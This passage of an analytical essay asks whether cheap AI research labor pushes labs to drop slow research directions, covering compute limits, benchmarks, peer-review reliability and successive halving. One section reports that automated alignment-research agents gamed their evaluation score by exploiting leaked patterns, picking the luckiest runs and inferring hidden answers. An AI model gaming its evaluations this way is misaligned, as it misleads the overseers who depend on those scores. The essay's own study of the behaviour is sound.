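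The industrial estimates are also mostly short-run. Over longer periods, companies reorganize to make better use of whichever input is plentiful, and *r* appears closer to zero. Fast-thinking AI researchers might complete that reorganization in days or weeks. As algorithms become more efficient, a lab can also run more experiments on the same chips.

Davidson's last argument is that a lab needs only one good way around a compute shortage. It might extrapolate from small experiments, design better ones, or improve the software around a model instead of the model itself. This makes a hard limit on overall progress less likely, but a lab that gets around the shortage by moving to work that needs little compute will move away from slow directions that need a lot.

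Some of the compute savings would come from ending experiments sooner. Davidson's list of what abundant labor could do includes "stopping experiments early wherever possible." An agent that watches every run and ends the unpromising ones frees chips for other work, possibly including slow work. But this saves compute only when early results predict later ones. If they don't, the lab uses its extra labor to abandon good ideas faster, and recent agents have often misjudged early results.

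Davidson calls his essay a rough note, and there was little direct evidence on AI companies when he wrote it. A later attempt to estimate how well compute and labor substitute for each other used figures for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek, the longest series running from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper over that period, while researchers' pay stayed about level. If a company needs the two in fixed proportions, cheaper compute won't make it buy much more compute per employee. These companies did buy much more, which suggests that compute and labor can substitute for each other.

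The researchers measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − *r*). They counted compute in two ways and got opposite answers.

| How they counted compute | Estimated elasticity | What it would mean for 900 times the labor, with *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total research computing | 2.58 | About 300 times the pace |
| Number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for | −0.10, or about zero | No gain |

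Near-frontier experiments are comparable in size to a company's largest models. They became more expensive even as compute got cheaper, because the models grew so quickly. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

The researchers lean toward the pessimistic version, but without much confidence. They had to guess many of the figures. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and they assumed that research compute was a constant multiple of training compute. They also treated all labor as equally skilled, which leaves out Davidson's point about smarter workers.

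Both answers could be right for different projects. Cheap labor may help a lot when a small model can test a direction, because agents can run many more tests on the same chips, but it may hardly help when testing requires a model near the frontier. Slow directions include both kinds, so we can't tell from a single company-wide value of *r* which ones will lose funding.

### What researchers expected in 2024

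In March 2024, before research agents could do much, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that every employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which is the same 900-fold increase in labor. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that they guessed AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster. With *a* = 0.5, those guesses correspond to values of *r* from about −1 to −0.07, almost the whole range in dispute.

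Most of the five thought the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting in a backlog for compute. They expected small experiments to gain more than large ones, because coding is most of the work in a small experiment. They disagreed about how much better planning would help. One argued that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noisy results limit how much better anyone can get. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI researchers might speed up research by running more of those.

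The guesses came from five people in the interviewers' own professional networks, so they were never strong evidence, and they are now more than two and a half years old. But compute still came up as a limiting factor in 11 of the newer interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compared with five for data. Some participants saw compute as a temporary engineering problem, and others as a physical limit on very rapid progress.

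### What happened by late 2026

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

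The evidence has some large gaps. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Faster improvement on well-specified tasks also doesn't show how slow directions fared, since a company could speed up on those tasks partly by dropping its slow projects.

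METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But companies also use compute for experiments, and faster researchers need more of it. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute in step with its researchers' productivity. When he counts that expansion, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

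Tadepalli illustrates this with a version of the formula in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. A lab with fixed compute would then need 3.5 times as much labor to double its pace, but only twice as much if its compute also doubled. So a lab that can't get more chips should probably expect less from cheap labor than Anthropic got, and its slow projects would face more competition for the chips it has.

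In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of the work. A bottleneck would produce this result, because speeding up some steps has little effect if the others take most of the time. But the bottleneck could be people rather than compute, since the report found that humans remained involved. The companies also measured different things, so the contrast doesn't show that one has a worse chip shortage.

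More compute doesn't seem to help some agents. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers. Half the papers had underpowered experiments, such as tests on one small dataset or with a single random seed. The team then gave one of the agents, OpenAI's Codex, more powerful chips for the eight topics that needed them. Its average score from AI reviewers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. The researchers concluded that experiment design, not compute, was limiting the agent.

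That conclusion is probably right for Codex on those topics, but this was a poor test of agents in general. Codex planned fewer experiments than the other agents, averaging 5.7 per paper against 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, so it had less use for better chips. The models are also several generations old. A compute shortage may appear only once agents have better judgment, because an agent that designs larger and more careful studies could easily run out of compute where Codex didn't.

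### Getting more from each experiment

A lab that chooses its experiments better needs fewer of them. TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark comparing models with human experts, measures this skill separately from coding. Its eight problems cover areas such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. A model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, kept the same across attempts, writes and runs the code. Each attempt has up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip.

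Twenty-four human experts tried the problems under the same conditions, at least two on each, and the best human attempt on each problem became the baseline. If the best expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its real advantage could be quite small, but that advantage is over the best expert on each problem rather than a typical one.

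In the production function, using compute 2.3 times as efficiently has the same effect as having 2.3 times as much of it. At *r* = −1, unlimited labor can at most double the pace of research, but getting 2.3 times as much from every chip-hour raises that limit to 4.6 times the original pace. Smarter agents can therefore partly overcome a compute shortage that more agents can't, which is a good reason to doubt forecasts that treat AI labor only as extra workers.

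Some of the savings may come from skipping experiments whose results models can predict, which would leave more chips for the others. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. The models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the best prediction that random variation allows. Prediction probably helps least when a direction is new, since there are few earlier results to use.

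A long-horizon bet also requires the agent to keep making progress when nothing seems to be working, and TasteVal provides much less evidence about that. The agent doesn't choose the problem or decide whether it deserves years of work. It gets a clear score after every submission, usually in under ten minutes, whereas a slow research direction may go years without a useful one. On four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert's when the scoring method and scores were hidden. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of that drop, and the experts never had to work without scores.

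The efficiency measure also favors quick results. Suppose one agent matches the expert's final score after 10 hours and never improves again. In a direct comparison with the expert, it gets a multiplier of 4. Another agent spends most of its time on groundwork, matches the expert after 35 hours and then does far better in the last five. The second agent would be the better choice for a long-horizon bet, but it gets a multiplier of only 1.14 because the measure doesn't count improvement beyond the expert's score.

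Models have improved more slowly on a separate measure, based on final scores, that counts late progress. That measure has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, while efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. There are some signs of greater persistence, though. Fable 5.1 improved its chosen solution after the 30th hour in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a structural component that was new to the literature. Neither did the human experts' submissions, so 40 chip-hours may be too little for that kind of work. A good score on TasteVal shows that an agent can use a small budget efficiently on a problem someone else has chosen. That should help with many of the individual steps in a slow project, but it isn't evidence that the agent will stay with the project from one step to the next.

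### Ideas that need a large model

Choosing experiments well saves the most compute when a small experiment can answer the question, but some ideas look bad until someone tries them on a large model. One researcher interviewed in 2024 gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team with only the older models could have dropped one of the most important methods in the field, however many careful tests it ran.

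The automated alignment researchers, the nine agents that beat two people at weak-to-strong supervision, ran into this limit. Their attempts to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, or in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt, mostly failed. Wen and colleagues think the small models may not have been capable enough for either method. If so, running the agents longer at $22 an hour wouldn't help, because more tests on the same models would probably fail for the same reason.

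Success on a small model can be misleading too. One of the agents' best methods estimated how likely each of the weak teacher's judgments was to be correct, trained the strong model on those estimates, and then revised the estimates. It recovered 78% of the performance gap in the original experiment. But when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

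They suspect they tested the method badly. It needs the large model's own opinion about which of two replies is better, and they got that opinion by making the model answer immediately with a single token. The resulting preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. They didn't try letting the model reason first, which might have worked better. The research direction may still be good, but finding out would take another trial at production scale. A failed test on a small model takes little compute to repeat, but a production-scale trial would compete with everything else the company wants to train.

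Suppose a lab has 100 ideas. Ten would work on a large model, but only four of those would also work on a small one. A small test takes 10 chip-hours and a large one takes 10,000. Testing every idea on a small model takes 1,000 chip-hours and finds four good ones. Finding the other six means running large tests on the 96 that failed, which takes 960,000 chip-hours. Free labor doesn't reduce that number unless agents can tell which of the failed ideas are worth testing on a large model. If they could narrow the 96 to 20 without losing any of the six, the large tests would take 200,000 chip-hours.

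Davidson has a good reply to the general worry. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he says it didn't. But this record includes only the ideas that labs found, so we can't tell from it whether they also dropped ideas that would have worked on larger models.

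Retrying an idea gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Tests that once needed a near-frontier model become affordable, so agents could keep a list of ideas that failed on small models and retest the most promising ones with each new generation of models.

### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Even a lab with plenty of chips can't run every experiment at once, because some depend on earlier results. Trammell compares AI research to a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers work on it, the factory won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes. They have to find an improvement, build it and test it, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test more changes in parallel, but without one, adding engineers would soon stop helping.

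Labor can do little about this in the earlier example of a project with twelve two-month experiments, each based on the previous result. Suppose people need a month after each experiment to analyze it and prepare the next one, so the project takes three years. If agents do that work in a day, it takes just over two. With 900 times as many agents, it would still take two years, because the experiments would run no faster. If the project has a 20% risk of being closed each year, the shorter schedule raises its chance of surviving to the end from 51% to about 64%. That's a real improvement, but a project whose experiments take hours would speed up far more.

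More compute can shorten the wait, but the amount needed rises rapidly. Suppose a two-year project consists of twelve two-month experiments in sequence, and each has three possible results that call for different next experiments. The lab could run all three possible follow-ups alongside the first experiment and use only the one it needs. That completes two steps in two months but takes four experiments instead of two. Repeating this for the whole project cuts two years to one and doubles the total compute. To finish everything in two months, the lab would have to run every possible sequence at once, which would take 265,720 experiments.

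Labor can help here indirectly. If agents can rule out two of the three possible results in advance, the lab saves the time and compute it would have spent on those branches. Agents might also redesign a project so that fewer steps depend on each other. Trammell expects AI researchers to coordinate much better than people, partly because new copies can start with everything the others know. But he thinks the number of researchers a lab can use productively at one time will always be limited, and that raising the limit is a research problem too.

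TasteVal measures only this sequential kind of efficiency. Its agents had one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2.3 means reaching the same score in less than half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean a lab could finish the same work in the same time with half the chips, because extra chips only let an agent try more things in each round, while a longer run gives it more chances to learn from its results.

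Having to run experiments one after another is a weaker reason to abandon a project than a shortage of chips. A project that runs one experiment at a time may use few chips, and its agents cost little while they wait. But it needs a funder who can tolerate a fixed wait. Cheap labor may make the wait harder to tolerate, because the same funder will be getting results from other projects much sooner.

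### AI researchers use chips too

In the scenario used for the 2024 interviews, the company had separate compute for running its AI copies. In practice, AI agents run on the same kinds of chips as their experiments, so a lab that adds agents may have to cut back on experiments.

Suppose AI does all of a lab's research labor, and progress follows the version of the formula that Tadepalli uses. With a fixed number of chips, the lab would do best to use 55% of them to run its AI researchers and 45% for experiments. A lab with human researchers could have used all its chips for experiments. Research could still speed up a lot, since the AI labor may contribute far more to progress than the experiments it displaces. But a direction that needs long runs on many chips would be competing for less than half the chips that were available for experiments when humans did the research.

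On small problems, the agents can already cost more than the experiments. An average TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including at most $100 for the experiments' chip time. The rest paid for the AI models, including the one that wrote the code. These are outside customers' prices, so a lab's own costs would be lower. People cost far more, at $9,123 per run on the same basis.

Agents can also use more of their own compute to save on experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It often predicted the results and listed the conditions under which it would stop a run. It was about 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero. The extra thinking cost roughly $140 per run and saved less than $30 of chip time, so it wasn't worthwhile on problems this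 small. If the experiments had cost $10,000, the same gain would have saved about $2,750.

Careful thinking is therefore most useful in the directions that use the most compute, as long as someone can state in advance what would justify stopping. Competition for chips matters much less for a direction that needs hardly any experiments. Chen and colleagues estimate that running one agent costs about $4 an hour. Even if a shortage made chips four times as valuable, that agent would cost $16 an hour, about a ninth of what they paid a person. A slow theory project would still be cheap to continue, but a slow project that needs large training runs could cost more than it did before AI.

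## Is evaluation what forces early abandonment?

Even when labor and chips are nearly free, a funder may close a slow project because nobody can tell whether it is working. The result that would justify the spending is years away, so the funder has to rely on interim signs such as benchmark scores, accepted papers and demonstrations, which favor work that shows early gains.

Bad judgment can end a project even when there is enough labor and compute, as it did when the shadow-evaluation agents dropped ambitious ideas after weak tests. Cheap labor could make judging harder by giving the same few experts many more projects to assess, or easier if agents can do some of the assessment.

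### Telling a slow success from a failure

Suppose a lab tracks three research directions on one benchmark, where the score typically varies by 2 points from run to run. After a year, the quick direction has gained 4 points and will eventually gain 6. The slow direction has gained half a point but will gain 20 by its fifth year. The hopeless direction will never gain anything.

With two runs of each direction, the quick one leads the hopeless one by twice the typical error in that comparison, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. The slow direction's lead is an eighth as large, so the lab needs 64 times as many runs, or 128 of each, to be equally sure of it.

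Agents could manage all those runs cheaply if each one needed little compute. But the lab would learn only that the slow direction had gained half a point. It would still need a reason to expect 20, and it couldn't get one from the benchmark. If the first year went into groundwork that didn't affect the score at all, the lab couldn't tell the slow direction from the hopeless one, however many runs it did.

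AI may already be drawing scientists toward work with earlier results. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found a tilt toward safer questions. About half said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, according to an interview with Mihai Codreanu (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). But most also reported broader research agendas and greater ambition, so scientists aren't simply retreating from risk. The survey doesn't show whether anyone ended a slow project early.

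### Anthropic's claim about the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues write that the key bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. In its summary, Anthropic says more cautiously that evaluation "could become" the core bottleneck. The argument is that when agents can try hundreds of ideas cheaply, the scarce resource is a test they can optimize against without exploiting its flaws.

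The evidence comes from the experiment with nine agents. The researchers chose the problem because a single score measured success. To protect that score, they removed patterns from the data that agents could exploit, kept the right answers out of the agents' workspaces and scored the results on a separate server.

The agents still gamed the score, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some found patterns in the data that gave away the right answers, so they didn't need to learn anything from the weak teacher. Others trained many times and kept the luckiest run, inferred hidden answers from the scores they received, or found another way to get the answers directly. The agents found new weaknesses when the researchers fixed one.

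Two defenses against gaming didn't work well. Limiting how often agents could submit their work stopped the gaming only when the limit was as low as around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. With any practical limit, the agents chose their submissions more carefully and kept gaming the evaluation. Adding test questions from a different source didn't reliably expose the gaming, because those questions shared some of the patterns that agents exploited in math and coding. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

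Gaming an evaluation can lead funders to abandon a slow research direction, because it makes competing methods look better than they are. If a gamed method scores 0.9 and an early-stage method that isn't gamed scores 0.3, a funder who ranks projects by score will drop the second. Avoiding this requires people who inspect the methods as well as the results.

In this experiment, evaluation was harder than Wen and colleagues had expected, but it doesn't seem to have held the work back yet. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the gamed entries, and the researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. Their claim is mainly a forecast about problems that have no such convenient score. Even when a problem has one, using a method in production raises vaguer questions, such as whether it is compatible with the company's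 existing systems.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

The survey by Codreanu and colleagues suggests something similar is happening across science. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 41% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages such as physical experiments and data collection.

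Checking AI's work takes time too. Of the scientists who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The average saving is nearly seven hours a week, and a quarter of that is about an hour and 45 minutes. Many scientists therefore still save much of that time after checking, and the experiments look like the larger constraint.

The survey's respondents were scientists recruited through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The survey also didn't measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though Codreanu told Gamble that many seem worth considering.

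A lab can return to a backlogged idea later, so a backlog is not the same as abandonment. But it makes a long experiment harder to justify, because running one keeps other ideas waiting. Suppose a lab has two benches, and each can handle 12 one-month experiments a year. If only 12 ideas are waiting, one bench is free for a year-long experiment. If 100 are waiting, the year-long experiment leaves 12 more of them untested that year.

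Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives an example of how quickly AI can generate hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent nearly ten years finding out how one group of drug-resistant bacteria passes on its resistance. Before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent that proposes and ranks hypotheses. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, and the one it ranked first was the same as the team's.

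Having that list at the start could have saved the team years. But Penadés could recognize the right explanation immediately only because his team had already done the work. Another lab would have needed many experiments to test five plausible explanations. Google DeepMind says the gap between proposing ideas and validating them is mostly widening outside fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Automated laboratories may help in some fields, but experiments that depend on growing cells will still take time.

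### How reliable are the judges?

When experiments can't settle whether a direction is working, funders ask experts. Peer review gives some idea of how consistent the experts' answers will be. In 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees, without telling either committee that another was reading the same paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about accepting 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If both had chosen at random while accepting the same number of papers, they would have disagreed on 35%. In a smaller experiment in 2014, described in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the committees disagreed on 26%.

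The two committees disagreed on 23% of papers overall, but when one accepted a paper, the other rejected it 51% of the time. Many of these papers were borderline, and counting the closest calls as agreement lowers the overall disagreement rate to 16%. The committees were judging finished papers, and someone who reviews a slow project in its second year has much less evidence.

Choices become more arbitrary as judges become more selective. If the conference had accepted only the papers that its committees picked for talks or special attention, one committee would have chosen 29 and the other 25, with three in common. This is partly because these picks also depended on how interesting a paper would be to a broad audience, which is a more subjective question. The result is still worrying for slow research, because if AI multiplies proposals while budgets stay the same, funders will have to accept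 a smaller fraction of them, and a slow project may have to get through this more arbitrary selection every year.

AI reviewers may have the same problem. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that scores from one such tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, match a human reviewer's about as well as two humans' scores match each other. Human reviewers often disagree, so that isn't a high standard.

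In the shadow evaluations, the agents had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it named many of the faults that the human experts later found, such as hand-picked examples and broad conclusions from a few tests. But it was too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. It also mixed the fatal problems with many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents also consulted outside AI tools, including the Stanford reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

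Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how accurate the AI reviews were, because both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. For slow research, the serious mistake is rejecting sound work, and this experiment couldn't measure how often the AI reviewers do that because it included no sound papers.

A larger study has the opposite limitation. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported with evidence. On a combined measure, a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60%, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human,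 but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported.

These models are no longer the newest, so current ones may do better. But the journals had published all 82 papers, and the scientists rated criticisms, not decisions to accept or reject. A reviewer can find real faults in a project and still be wrong that it should end. One weakness that Kim and colleagues identified, being too critical of minor issues, could be especially harmful to a young research direction, which usually has many of them.

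### How frequent reviews can do harm

When reviews cost less, a funder may hold more of them, which gives reviewers more chances to wrongly reject a sound slow project. Suppose each review has a 20% chance of making this mistake, the errors are independent, and one rejection ends the project. A sound project then has a 51% chance of surviving three reviews (0.8³) but only an 11% chance of surviving ten (0.8¹⁰).

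More accurate reviewers don't fix this if reviews are frequent enough. If each review has a 2% chance of wrongly ending a sound project, the project has only a 13% chance of surviving 100 reviews. An agent that reconsiders its direction after every experiment could easily reach that number.

The remedy is to combine evidence from several reviews before deciding. If the funder stops a project only after five rejections in ten reviews, rather than after the first, the chance of wrongly stopping a sound project falls from 89% to 3%. If each review has a 70% chance of rejecting a hopeless project, the funder will still stop 95% of those. The drawback is that a hopeless project lasts about seven reviews on average instead of 1.4, though cheap labor makes that delay more affordable.

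A funder can also use more reviewers for each decision. If five independent reviewers decide by majority vote, the chance of wrongly rejecting a sound project falls from 20% to 6% per decision, and the project's chance of surviving ten decisions rises from 11% to 55%. Cheap reviewing therefore helps long-horizon projects when funders use it to make each decision more accurate, but can hurt them when funders use it to make more decisions.

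When two committees reviewed a paper, NeurIPS accepted it if either committee recommended it, unless someone found a fatal flaw. This added 92 papers that the conference would otherwise have rejected, while four papers that one committee had accepted were rejected for fatal flaws. A funder could likewise continue a project if either of two reviewers supported it. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a project, this rule lowers the chance of a wrongful rejection to 4%, but it also raises the share of hopeless projects that pass each decision from 30% to 51%.

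### When reviewers make the same mistake

Combining reviews works much less well if the reviewers' errors have the same cause. Suppose they all rely on a test on a model that was too small, so that there is a 20% chance that every review of a sound project is wrong and an 80% chance that every review is right. The project's chance of surviving then no longer depends on how the funder uses the reviews:

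| When the funder stops a project | Survival with independent errors | Survival with identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| After any rejection, three reviews | 51% | 80% |
| After any rejection, ten reviews | 11% | 80% |
| After five rejections in ten reviews | 97% | 80% |

When reviews all share the same errors, reviewing often is less dangerous, but pooling the reviews doesn't help. Real errors are usually only partly shared. If something misleads every reviewer into rejecting the same 15% of sound projects, a panel of any size will wrongly reject at least that 15%.

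AI reviewers probably share more of their errors than people do. In the study by Kim and colleagues, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms and pairs of human reviewers in only 3%, even though the three AI models came from different companies. Two reviewers can overlap because both noticed a real fault, but Kim and colleagues also found 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that human reviewers didn't share, including a poor grasp of the methods that are normal in a subfield. Every AI reviewer on a panel could therefore misjudge a slow research direction that uses unusual methods.

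Human panels may also be becoming less independent. A funder who asks five people for reviews may get more than one written by the same model. At ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, a detector classified about 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*.

Kim and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers alongside human ones. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were not similar to any human criticism, so a mixed panel should notice more than either kind of reviewer alone. But if the original test was misleading, even a mixed panel may reach the wrong conclusion. The funder would then learn more from a different test, such as one on a larger model or a new dataset, than from another opinion about the original.

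### Can AI labor make evaluation cheaper?

Much of evaluation is ordinary research labor, such as rerunning experiments, reading code, finding out why something failed and building better tests. Agents can do a lot of this. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have become much better at reproducing published research over the past two years, and Wen and colleagues' agents diagnosed failed runs.

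AI reviewing already works on a large scale. The AAAI-26 conference used it on all 22,977 main-track submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that in a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and conference reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. AI reviewers can also inspect code and compare a paper with the literature, which human reviewers often don't have time to do.

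Wen and colleagues suggest a use closer to what a funder needs. Researchers often want to know how well a research direction would do with a given amount of computing, or which methods within it usually fail. Answering those questions takes a lot of human effort, but agents could now do the work. A funder would then have a small study of the direction as well as reviewers' opinions.

Agents may also waste fewer tests by choosing better candidates. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to establish a success rate. But if AI can raise the share of tests that succeed, a lab can make more discoveries with the same number of tests.

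Savings on evaluation could matter more as other costs fall. In the continual-learning example, evaluation is $800,000 of the original $4 million, or 20%. Once labor is free, evaluation is 40% of the remaining $2 million. If agents then halved the cost of evaluation, the project would cost $1.6 million and need an 8% chance of success to break even, down from 10%. Better decisions could help more. Reducing wrongful rejections from 20% to 6% per decision would raise a sound project's chance of surviving three decisions from 51% to 84%.

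Whether agents can improve those decisions depends on how well they handle questions without a clear answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They cite the shadow evaluations, but all three took part in those, so they aren't independent support. Two papers also can't show that the gap is growing, though agents' rapid progress on verifiable tasks makes that plausible.

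If they are right, agents will improve fastest at evaluation questions that have definite answers, such as whether the code works and whether a result can be reproduced. Those checks would prevent some premature abandonment, such as when a bug makes a good idea look bad. But they can't show whether a research direction deserves three more years. Repeating an experiment mostly corrects for chance, so ten repeats of a misleading test would only make the funder more confident in the wrong conclusion.

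In open-ended research, bad judgment therefore seems more likely than expensive labor to cause early abandonment, although the most direct evidence is still a handful of agent runs. Agents' judgment may also improve. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train agents to evaluate the vaguer kinds of research. Codreanu is optimistic that AI could help labs choose what to test by scoring hypotheses on qualities such as feasibility, novelty and expected value. Someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts. If feasibility counts for a lot, labs will keep choosing easy projects over slow ones, even if every score is accurate.

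A lab could test how far to trust such a judge by giving it the early records of old projects, including both slow successes and failures, and asking which ones to stop. This would measure how often the judge rejects sound slow work, which neither set of reviewed papers could show. The judge would have to not know how the projects ended, so famous successes would make poor test cases. The lab would also need good records of projects it abandoned and some way to find out which of them would have worked.

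## How should a fixed budget be divided between probing and persisting?

Until a lab has a judge it can trust, it has to fund some research directions without knowing whether they are working. It can try many briefly, or a few for long enough to see how they turn out. Machine-learning researchers face a smaller version of this choice whenever they tune a model, and they have developed rules for making it.

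### Successive halving

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training a model, such as the size of each training update. Fully training a model with every candidate setting usually takes too much compute. Successive halving uses less by training every candidate a little, dropping the worse half, doubling the training for the rest, and repeating until one is left. Each round uses about the same amount of compute, because half as many candidates each get twice as much training.

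*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) developed the method for a problem like finding the best of several slot machines in a limited number of plays. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applied it to choosing hyperparameters, where it typically reached similar accuracy about ten times faster than standard methods. The method needs only about two evaluations per candidate, however large the budget, which would suit a lab with few expert judges.

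The method relies on early scores to predict later ones. Jamieson and Talwalkar show that comparing two candidates is safe once each one's current score is within half the gap between their final scores of its own final score. If one direction will end at 80 and another at 70, both must be within 5 points of their final scores. A slow direction that will reach 80 but now scores 10 is still 70 points away, and the lab can't tell, because it doesn't know the final scores. For the same reason, nobody can rule out that a poor-looking candidate is the best one. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) calls the tendency to discard slow starters "short-horizon bias".

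### Sixteen directions and one late success

Suppose a lab has 16 research directions and 64 units of compute. One direction will pay off, but it looks just like the other 15 until it has had 10 units. Successive halving spends 16 units in each of four rounds:

| Round | Directions still funded | Units each gets | Total each has had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
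| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

The good direction gets its tenth unit only in round four, so the lab finds it only if it is one of the last two left. The earlier scores contain no information, so the lab is effectively choosing the survivors at random, and the good direction survives with probability 2/16, or 1/8. If the lab instead picks six directions at random and gives each one 10 units, it finds the good one with probability 6/16, or 3/8.

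Suppose cheap labor doubles what the budget buys, perhaps because agents make the experiments run twice as efficiently. Each direction gets twice as much in every round of halving, so the last four have had 14 units each by the end of round three, and the lab finds the good direction with probability 1/4. If the lab instead funds each direction fully, it can now fund 12, and the probability rises to 3/4. The choice of rule matters more here than the doubling, because a lab that uses halving with 128 units is still less likely to succeed than one that fully funds six directions with 64.

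### When early scores are informative

Halving does much better if the good direction tends to look promising early. With 64 units, the good direction has to survive three cuts to reach round four. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each cut, halving finds it 51% of the time (0.8³), compared with 38% for full funding. The two rules are equally likely to find it if the chance per cut is 72%. If early scores always put the good direction in the better half, halving never misses it.

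With a larger budget, early scores have to be more accurate for halving to beat full funding. With 128 units, the good direction has to survive only two cuts, so at 80% accuracy per cut, halving finds it 64% of the time, while full funding finds it 75% of the time. Halving now needs 87% accuracy per cut to break even, because a lab that can finish most of its directions gains less from dropping any. The same early scores can therefore justify halving in a lab with little compute and full funding in a lab with more. However, giving each direction more compute before the first cut may also make its score more reliable, which would favor halving.

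In hyperparameter tuning, early scores are often good enough to decide which candidates to drop. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) tested an aggressive version of halving on three image datasets, keeping only a quarter of the candidates after each round. It beat every other method by a wide margin on two datasets and nearly tied for first on the third.

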